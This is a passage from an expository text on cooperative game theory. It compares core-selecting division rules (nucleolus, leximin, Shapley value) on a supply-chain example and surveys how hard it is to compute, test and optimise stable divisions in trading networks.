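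Solutions of this kind always exist in the assignment game, and one of them gives each agent the midpoint between its best and worst core payoffs. This is because removing the trade between two partners lowers their best stable payoffs by the same amount, so the difference between those payoffs does not change. If both partners then reduce their claims equally until the claims are compatible, Nash's rule preserves the difference and leads to the midpoint. Vazirani had noted that the fairness properties of a mixture of the two extreme corners were unclear, and this result justifies the midpoint in terms of bargaining. In Vazirani's market, the midpoint is also the leximin division.

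Credibility does not always narrow the choice. When every trade is worth 1, Rong and Tang prove that it adds only one requirement to stability: partners who trade with each other in every efficient allocation must get ½ each. A stricter version would use the same bargaining rule to calculate the outside options, but it may have no stable solution. Suppose one seller faces two buyers and either trade is worth 1. If talks with buyer 1 failed, the seller would get ½ from buyer 2, so the rule gives the seller ¾ and buyer 1 ¼. This division is unstable because buyer 2, who gets nothing, would pay the seller more than ¾.

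### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each agent the average amount it adds to the value of the group already present, taken over all orders in which the agents can arrive. This definition does not require the division to be stable. In a convex game, however, the agents' contributions in any given order form a core division, so their average is in the core too.

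The supply chain game is not convex, and its Shapley value is outside the core. D2 adds 5 in the 2 of 24 orders where it arrives after P and B but before D1, and nothing in the others, so its average is 10/24 = 5/12. The Shapley value gives P and B 11/4 each, D1 13/12 and D2 5/12. P, D1 and B together get 6 7/12, which is less than the 7 they could earn without D2.

| Rule | Supply chain (P, D1, B, D2) | Line of four |
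|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | (3, 1, 3, 0) | (⅓, ⅔, ⅔, ⅓) |
| Leximin and leximax | (2½, 2, 2½, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Shapley value | (11/4, 13/12, 11/4, 5/12) | (5/12, 7/12, 7/12, 5/12) |

The conflict arises because the Shapley value rewards D2 for what it would add to markets without D1, while the core allows D2 no more than it adds to the actual market. There is still a case for paying D2, because its presence benefits P and B. Without D2, the Shapley value would give P, D1 and B 7/3 each. With D2, P and B each get 5/12 more, at D1's expense, and D2 also gets 5/12. This payment is one answer to Shapley and Shubik's question about what an idle trader's service to others is worth. But P, D1 and B can refuse to make it, because D2 adds nothing when D1 is available.

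The line of four is not a convex game either, but its Shapley value is in the core.

### Whose gains count, and how

Leximin and leximax treat a dollar for the producer as comparable to a dollar for the buyer. Finster and colleagues call their concern for the distribution of utility "purely normative", and the core does not require it. Lorenz dominance partly answers this objection. By a 1929 theorem of Hardy, which Maniyar uses, a Lorenz-dominant division maximises the sum of U(xᵢ) for every increasing concave function U, so there is no need to agree on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as an agent gets richer. But the theorem applies the same function to everyone, so it does not help if a dollar matters more to a small producer than to a large buyer with the same gain.

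These rules also compare gains from this market rather than wealth. If B earned 2 elsewhere and leximin compared total incomes, it would give P 3½ and B 1½ instead of 2½ each. The nucleolus would not change, because it compares what each coalition gets with what it could earn alone.

Counting agents can also let a firm gain by splitting in two, so neither leximin nor the nucleolus is safe to use where agents can split. Suppose P splits into a factory and a sales company, and every route needs both. Leximin would then give 7/4 each to the factory, the sales company, D1 and B, so P's owners would get 3½ instead of 2½. The nucleolus would give them 4 instead of 3.

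The choice of rule also affects how much payoffs change when the data change. If D2's handling cost falls from 3 to 2, D1's payoff falls from 2 to 1 under leximin, from 1 to ½ under the nucleolus, and from 13/12 to 5/6 under the Shapley value. The drop is largest under leximin because leximin gives D1 the highest payoff that stability allows.

A new agent can have a much larger effect. A seller and a buyer with a trade worth 1 get ½ each under all these rules. If an identical second buyer arrives, the core gives the seller everything, while the Shapley value gives it only ⅔. The seller's payoff in the core rises gradually with the strength of the competition. If the second buyer values the good at c, between 0 and 1, the seller gets the larger of ½ and c under leximin and (1 + c)/2 under the nucleolus.

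A rule that selects only core divisions must give zero to any agent who gets zero in all of them. In the assignment game, this affects only inessential agents, because some core division pays every essential agent, and leximin therefore does too. Finster and colleagues state that leximin also pays every essential agent in any market with a non-empty core and at most three essential agents. The market where seller A has two units and seller C has one is a counterexample. Only A and the two buyers are essential there, but A gets zero in every core division. The proof leaves out inessential agents such as C, whose presence guarantees each buyer a payoff of 1 even though C is unpaid.

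Paying such an agent requires limiting others' ability to leave. In the supply chain, a mild limit is enough. If leaving cost any coalition at least 5/12, P, D1 and B could no longer gain by dropping D2, and no group would have a reason to reject the Shapley value.

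## How hard is it to compute a stable division?

The rules for choosing a stable division are easy to apply by hand to the supply chain with two dealers, which has only four agents. In a larger market, the amount of computation depends on the task:

- Compute the value w(C) of a coalition.
- Find one core division.
- Test whether a given division is in the core.
- Optimise over the core, for example to find the most that one agent can get, or the leximin division.

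Finding a stable division by listing every coalition constraint and giving the list to a linear-programming solver is impractical when there are many agents. With 30 agents, the list has 1,073,741,822 constraints. A computer that wrote a million constraints per second would finish in 18 minutes, but with 60 agents it would need more than 36,000 years. Computing the right-hand side of each constraint is also an optimisation problem. If the members of a coalition have 40 possible trades among themselves, w(C) is the value of the best of about a trillion sets of trades.

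Computer scientists usually call a task tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input ("polynomial time"). Grabisch and Tiwary point out that all these tasks are trivially tractable if the input is the full list of coalition values, because that list is exponentially long. A trading network gives a much shorter description of the same game, consisting of the trades and a rule for each agent's valuation. The tasks differ sharply in difficulty when the number of steps is compared with the length of this shorter input.

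| Task | Two sides, at most one trade per agent | Several trades per agent, full substitutability |
|---|---|---|
| Compute w(C) | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Find one core division | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Test a given division | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Optimise over the core | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

The two hardness entries mean that no polynomial-time algorithm works for every such market unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

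### Finding one core division

Under full substitutability, equilibrium prices exist and lead to a core division, so it is enough to find such prices. At any prices p, add up the highest utility that each agent could attain:

$$L(p) = \sum_{i \in N} \max_{\Phi \subseteq \Omega_i} u_i(\Phi, p).$$

The equilibrium prices are exactly those that minimise this sum, L, and the minimum is w(N). This follows from the duality argument behind the test for equilibrium. Each agent's highest utility is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the prices, so L is convex. Therefore, if no small change to a price list lowers L, no other price list gives a lower value.

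Suppose either dealer in the supply chain can buy from P at 4 and sell to B at 9. The highest attainable utilities are then 2 for P, 4 for D1, 2 for D2 and 1 for B. They add up to 9, although the market can create only 7, because both dealers want to trade and P has only one unit. Raising the purchase prices to 5 gives P 1 more and each dealer 1 less, so the sum falls to 8. Lowering the sale prices to 8 then reduces it to 7. The highest utilities are now 3 for P, 2 for D1, 0 for D2 and 2 for B, which is a core division that we can find without knowing which trades take place.

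Finster and colleagues analyse a market that finds prices in this way with little coordination. A clock shows the current price of each trade, and randomly called agents update what they want to buy and sell at those prices. Finster and colleagues prove convergence by treating the process as a form of stochastic subgradient descent, which minimises a convex function in small, noisy steps.

Candogan and colleagues turn the search for an efficient allocation into a flow problem. Each agent becomes a cluster of points, one for each of its possible trades and one spare. For each trade, an arc joins the seller's point to the buyer's point, and further arcs join the spare points. A unit of flow along a trade's arc means the trade happens. The cost of a flow is minus the social welfare of its trades, so a minimum-cost flow gives an efficient allocation.

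To see whether a flow can be improved, the algorithm considers small changes by each agent, such as replacing one purchase with another, dropping a sale, or adding both a purchase and a sale. The cost of a change is the value the agent would lose by making it. In the supply chain, switching from D2 to D1 combines one change by each of the four agents. D1 takes on a handling cost of 1 and D2 saves 3, so the total cost is −2. Under full substitutability, an allocation is efficient exactly when no closed loop of these changes has a negative total cost. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then computes equilibrium prices from the same costs.

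This algorithm doesn't need a full list of valuations. An agent with 20 possible trades has 1,048,576 sets of trades, but at each allocation the algorithm compares the agent's current set with at most 420 others, one for each ordered pair of its 21 points. The 2016 draft calls the method strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of steps doesn't depend on how large the valuations are. In the abstract of the 2021 published version, Candogan and colleagues say only that it runs in polynomial time.

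To compute w(C) for a smaller coalition C, we delete the other agents and their trades and run the same algorithm. Without full substitutability, however, even w(N) can be hard to compute. Suppose each buyer wants one particular bundle of three goods, and every good has a different owner. Finding w(N) then means choosing the most valuable collection of bundles that do not overlap. This problem is called set packing, and it is NP-hard. Finding a core division is at least as hard, since its payoffs add up to w(N).

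A stable division can be computed efficiently in some markets that violate full substitutability. Matching games, in which each agent can join at most one pair and the agents need not form two sides, include such markets. The ring of three traders is one example. *The Complexity of Matching Games* (2022) states that the core of a matching game is non-empty exactly when allowing half-size deals would not raise the highest total. In the ring, half-size deals would raise it from 2 to 3, so the core is empty. *The Stable Fixtures Problem with Payments* (Biró, Kern and colleagues, 2015) cites an algorithm that either finds a core division or shows that none exists. Its running time grows no faster than nm + n² log n for n agents and m possible pairs.

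If the core of a matching game is empty, a polynomial-time algorithm can still find a division that gives every coalition at least two-thirds of its value. Vazirani proved this and used a ring of three traders to show that no higher fraction is possible in general. In that ring, payoffs of ⅔ each give every pair 4/3, which is two-thirds of the 2 it could earn on its own.

### Testing a given division

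To test a division x that pays out w(N) and gives nobody less than 0, look for the coalition with the most to gain by leaving:

$$\max_C \,\bigl[w(C) - x(C)\bigr] \;=\; \max_{\Phi \subseteq \Omega}\; \sum_{i \,:\, \Phi_i \neq \emptyset} \bigl[v_i(\Phi_i) - x_i\bigr].$$

Here C may be empty, in which case its gain is 0. If the maximum is 0, x is in the core, and if it is positive, any coalition that attains it has an objection. Computing the right-hand side is the usual problem of finding an efficient allocation, except that each agent i now charges a fee of xᵢ for taking part.

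In the assignment game, any coalition's best trades split it into buyer–seller pairs and single agents, so a division that satisfies the constraints for all pairs and single agents also satisfies those for every other coalition. With 15 buyers and 15 sellers, this means checking 225 pairs, 30 single agents and the total, instead of about a billion coalitions.

Once agents can make several trades, checking pairs is not enough to establish stability. In the market where seller A has two free units, seller C has one, and each of two buyers values one unit at 1, payoffs of ½ each add up to the surplus of 2, and every buyer–seller pair gets the 1 it could earn. But A and the two buyers together get only 1½ and could earn 2 without C.

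In general, a constraint matters only if its coalition is a single agent or is worth more than any way of splitting it up. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call these essential coalitions in *Matroid Packing Games*. The six essential coalitions in the supply chain are the four single agents and the two chains that run from P through one dealer to B. A seller who can supply 29 customers at once may belong to more than 500 million essential coalitions. Testing whether a division is stable can still be easy, because the seller's best coalition contains each customer whose trade is worth more than that customer's payoff.

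The difficulty comes from the participation fee. But for a buyer or producer who makes at most one trade, the fee lowers the value of every possible trade by the same amount, and for a dealer who handles at most one unit, it works like a higher handling cost. Full substitutability still holds in both cases, so the flow algorithm can run the test. The algorithm therefore also works for larger versions of the supply chain with many such producers, dealers and buyers.

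An agent that can make several trades pays the fee only once, however many it makes. Such a fixed cost can violate full substitutability. If A's payoff is ½, its first sale in effect costs it ½ and its second costs nothing, so the two sales become complements.

Biró and colleagues study an extension of the matching game in which each agent can have several partners, and find where it becomes hard to test whether a division is stable. If nobody can have more than two partners, a coalition's best deals form paths and cycles. The researchers check the cycles with a method for the "tramp steamer problem", which is to find the round trip that gives a ship the highest ratio of profit to cost. According to *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* (2026), Sanità and Verberk have since corrected part of the argument for this case.

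Checking whether a division is in the core is co-NP-complete when each trader can have three partners, even if the market has two sides and every deal is worth 1. Every division outside the core has a short proof of this, consisting of a coalition that could earn more on its own and the deals it would make. No similarly short proof is known that works for every division in the core.

A simple calculation suggests why allowing a third partner makes the problem harder. Suppose each agent can have up to three partners and gets slightly less than 1½, with the shortfalls adding up to less than ½. A coalition of k agents can make at most 1½k deals, and it reaches this number only if every member has exactly three partners inside the coalition. Because the shortfalls are so small, only a coalition that reaches this number can object. Deciding whether a network contains a group in which everyone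 has exactly three partners is NP-complete. If agents can have only two partners and each gets slightly less than 1, an objecting coalition must consist of cycles, and a cycle is easy to find.

The two-sided version of this game is a trading network with full substitutability, so the hardness result applies to trading networks in general, including those without dealers. *Partitioned Matching Games for International Kidney Exchange* (2023) states that in such two-sided markets, finding a core division takes polynomial time, but testing whether a proposed division is in the core is co-NP-complete. Biró and colleagues allow each pair only one deal, but Gangam and colleagues cite a later proof that testing is equally hard when pairs can make several deals.

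Flow games, in which agents own pipes between a source and a sink, show a similar pattern. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, credit Fang and co-authors with proving that testing whether a division is stable is co-NP-complete in these games. If every pipe has a capacity of one unit, however, solutions to a dual linear programme describe the whole core, and testing is easy. A pipe owner resembles a dealer who buys units upstream and sells them downstream, and testing again becomes hard when one agent can handle several units.

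Testing whether an outcome is stable is easier than testing whether it is in the core, even though stability is the stricter requirement under full substitutability. Candogan and colleagues first check whether any agent wants to drop trades. They only need to consider dropping one trade, or one purchase together with one sale. They then search for a chain of new trades that would raise welfare when everyone may keep their old trades, so agents don't have to give up their existing payoffs to join. The number of steps grows at most with the fourth power of the number of agents and trades combined.

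A full list of equilibrium prices proves that a division is stable, and the proof is easy to check because each agent only has to check its own choice. Core divisions that don't come from an equilibrium have no such list. Unless NP = co-NP, which would be almost as surprising as P = NP, some of these divisions have no short proof of stability.

### Optimising over the core

Grabisch and Tiwary recall that for polytopes like the core, a polynomial-time algorithm for testing whether a point belongs to the polytope gives one for maximising any weighted sum of payoffs, and vice versa. Since testing is hard, so is optimisation. This is worst-case hardness, so many particular markets may still be solvable, and constraint generation is a practical way to try. It solves the problem with only a few coalition constraints, finds the coalition whose constraint the solution violates most, adds that constraint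 and repeats.

To find the most D1 can get in the supply chain, start with only the total of 7 and the rule that nobody gets less than 0. The first answer gives D1 everything. P, D2 and B get nothing but could earn 5 on their own, so we add the constraint that they get at least 5 together. The next answer might give D1 2 and D2 5. P, D1 and B then get 2 together but could earn 7, so we add the constraint that they get at least 7, which leaves D2 with 0. A third answer gives P 5, D1 2 and the others nothing. No coalition could earn more on its own than it gets here, so 2 is the most D1 can get. We needed only two of the ten constraints on pairs and groups of three.

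Each round requires finding the worst-treated coalition, which can itself be hard. Martínez Mori and Toriello use this type of method for games in which agents cannot transfer utility, where testing stability is also co-NP-complete. They apply it to service plans for Chicago's bus system.

Duality can give a much shorter description. In the assignment game, the core is exactly the set of optimal solutions to the dual of the linear programme that finds the best pairs, which has one constraint per pair. In a trading network with full substitutability, the equilibrium divisions have a similar description in terms of payoffs and prices together:

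$$x(N) = w(N), \qquad x_i \ge u_i(\Phi, p) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \Phi \subseteq \Omega_i .$$

With 30 agents and five possible trades each, this gives 960 inequalities in 105 variables. The number of inequalities doubles with each extra trade per agent but grows only in proportion to the number of agents. However, the description leaves out core divisions that equilibrium prices cannot support, such as the equal split in the market where the seller has a unit to spare.

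Vazirani's algorithm for the leximin division of an assignment game begins with an efficient allocation and any core division, then raises the lowest payoffs at a steady rate. In the market where buyer 1 and seller 1 gain 70, buyer 2 and seller 2 gain 100, and buyer 1 and seller 2 could gain 110, it could start from this core division:

| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
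| Start | 70 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| After a rise of t | 70 − t | 60 − t | t | 40 + t |
| Leximin, t = 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Seller 1 has the lowest payoff, so the method raises it at buyer 1's expense. Buyer 1 and seller 2 already get exactly the 110 they could gain together, so seller 2's payoff must rise as buyer 1's falls, which lowers buyer 2's. At t = 30, seller 1 and buyer 2 both have a payoff of 30. Any further increase for seller 1 would push buyer 2 below 30, so the process stops. Vazirani proves that the method runs in strongly polynomial time.

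Gangam and colleagues extend the approach to games where agents make several deals and to flow games, but only within the Owen set, which is the set of divisions that come from dual solutions. Doing the same over the whole core of a flow game is NP-hard. In a general trading network, linear programmes with constraint generation can still raise the minimum payoff step by step, but no polynomial-time guarantee is known.

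The nucleolus can also be computed by solving a series of linear programmes, each of which maximises the smallest excess not yet fixed. There are at most as many programmes as agents, but each has a constraint for almost every coalition. If the core is non-empty, constraints for the essential coalitions are enough.

*Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* reports an algorithm by Solymosi and Raghavan that finds the nucleolus of an assignment game with n agents in about n⁴ steps. A polynomial-time algorithm also exists for matching games in which each agent has at most one partner, but Vazirani notes that it relies on the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice. According to Liu and colleagues, games whose nucleolus is NP-hard to find include those with several partners per agent, flow games and spanning-tree games. The supply chain's nucleolus was easy to find because the chain has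 only six essential coalitions.

### Estimates and short descriptions

Camacho and colleagues estimate the shape of the whole core by choosing random weights for the agents' payoffs and maximising the weighted sum over the core. Each solution is a corner of the core, and the estimate consists of the averages of all the corners found. The tests used either random directions or random patterns of +1 and −1 as weights. The results below, averaged over 100 runs, use random directions for the savings game and sign patterns for the non-convex game.

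| Game | Agents | Corners of the core | Programmes solved | Corners found | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings game | 6 | 127 | 500 | 106 | 99.5% |
| Savings game | 8 | 1,405 | 1,000 | 543 | 97.5% |
| Non-convex game | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 13 | 62% |
| Non-convex game | 10 | 20 | 10,000 | 19.5 | 97% |

In the savings game with eight agents, fewer than half of the corners enclose almost all of the core, but in the non-convex game each missing corner leaves out a noticeable part. In a third test with 11 agents, solving 1,000 programmes took about six seconds, while listing every corner took around ten hours.

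Every division in the estimate is stable, because each programme includes all the coalition constraints. Including them all also limits the method to small games. The largest test had 13 agents and so 8,190 constraints, and the method needs every w(C) to be computed beforehand. For a large trading network, it would have to generate constraints as it ran.

Other researchers sample coalitions. Camacho and colleagues cite two examples. Yan and co-authors (2022) allow a division to violate a small fraction of the constraints, while Gemp and co-authors (2024) repeatedly adjust a division to satisfy randomly drawn constraints. These methods can handle more agents, but their guarantee is weaker. With 30 agents, a division that satisfies 99 per cent of the constraints could still give more than ten million coalitions a reason to leave.

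Extra variables can make an exact description of the core short enough for an ordinary solver, as prices do for the equilibrium divisions. Grabisch and Tiwary's short descriptions cover games in which only groups of up to k agents have dividends and no group of two or more has a negative one. They also cover some games in which groups of exactly k agents have negative dividends, if the dividends of smaller groups are large enough. In both cases, a single linear programme can test a division, find an objection or optimise over the core without the ellipsoid method. According to *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games*, Sanità and Verberk gave a compact description of this kind for matching games with at most two partners per agent.

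A linear programme of similar size can also check whether a game belongs to one of Grabisch and Tiwary's two classes. If groups of up to four agents can have dividends, convexity is a weaker condition than belonging to either class, but checking it is NP-hard. Grabisch and Tiwary prove that any linear description of the set of convex games of this type with n agents needs at least 1.5ⁿ⁻² inequalities, or about 10¹⁷ for 100 agents. The supply chain with two dealers is not convex. No short description of the core is known for trading networks in general. Under full substitutability, an algorithm that could always produce one in polynomial time would also make it easy to test whether a division is in the core, which would prove that P = NP.
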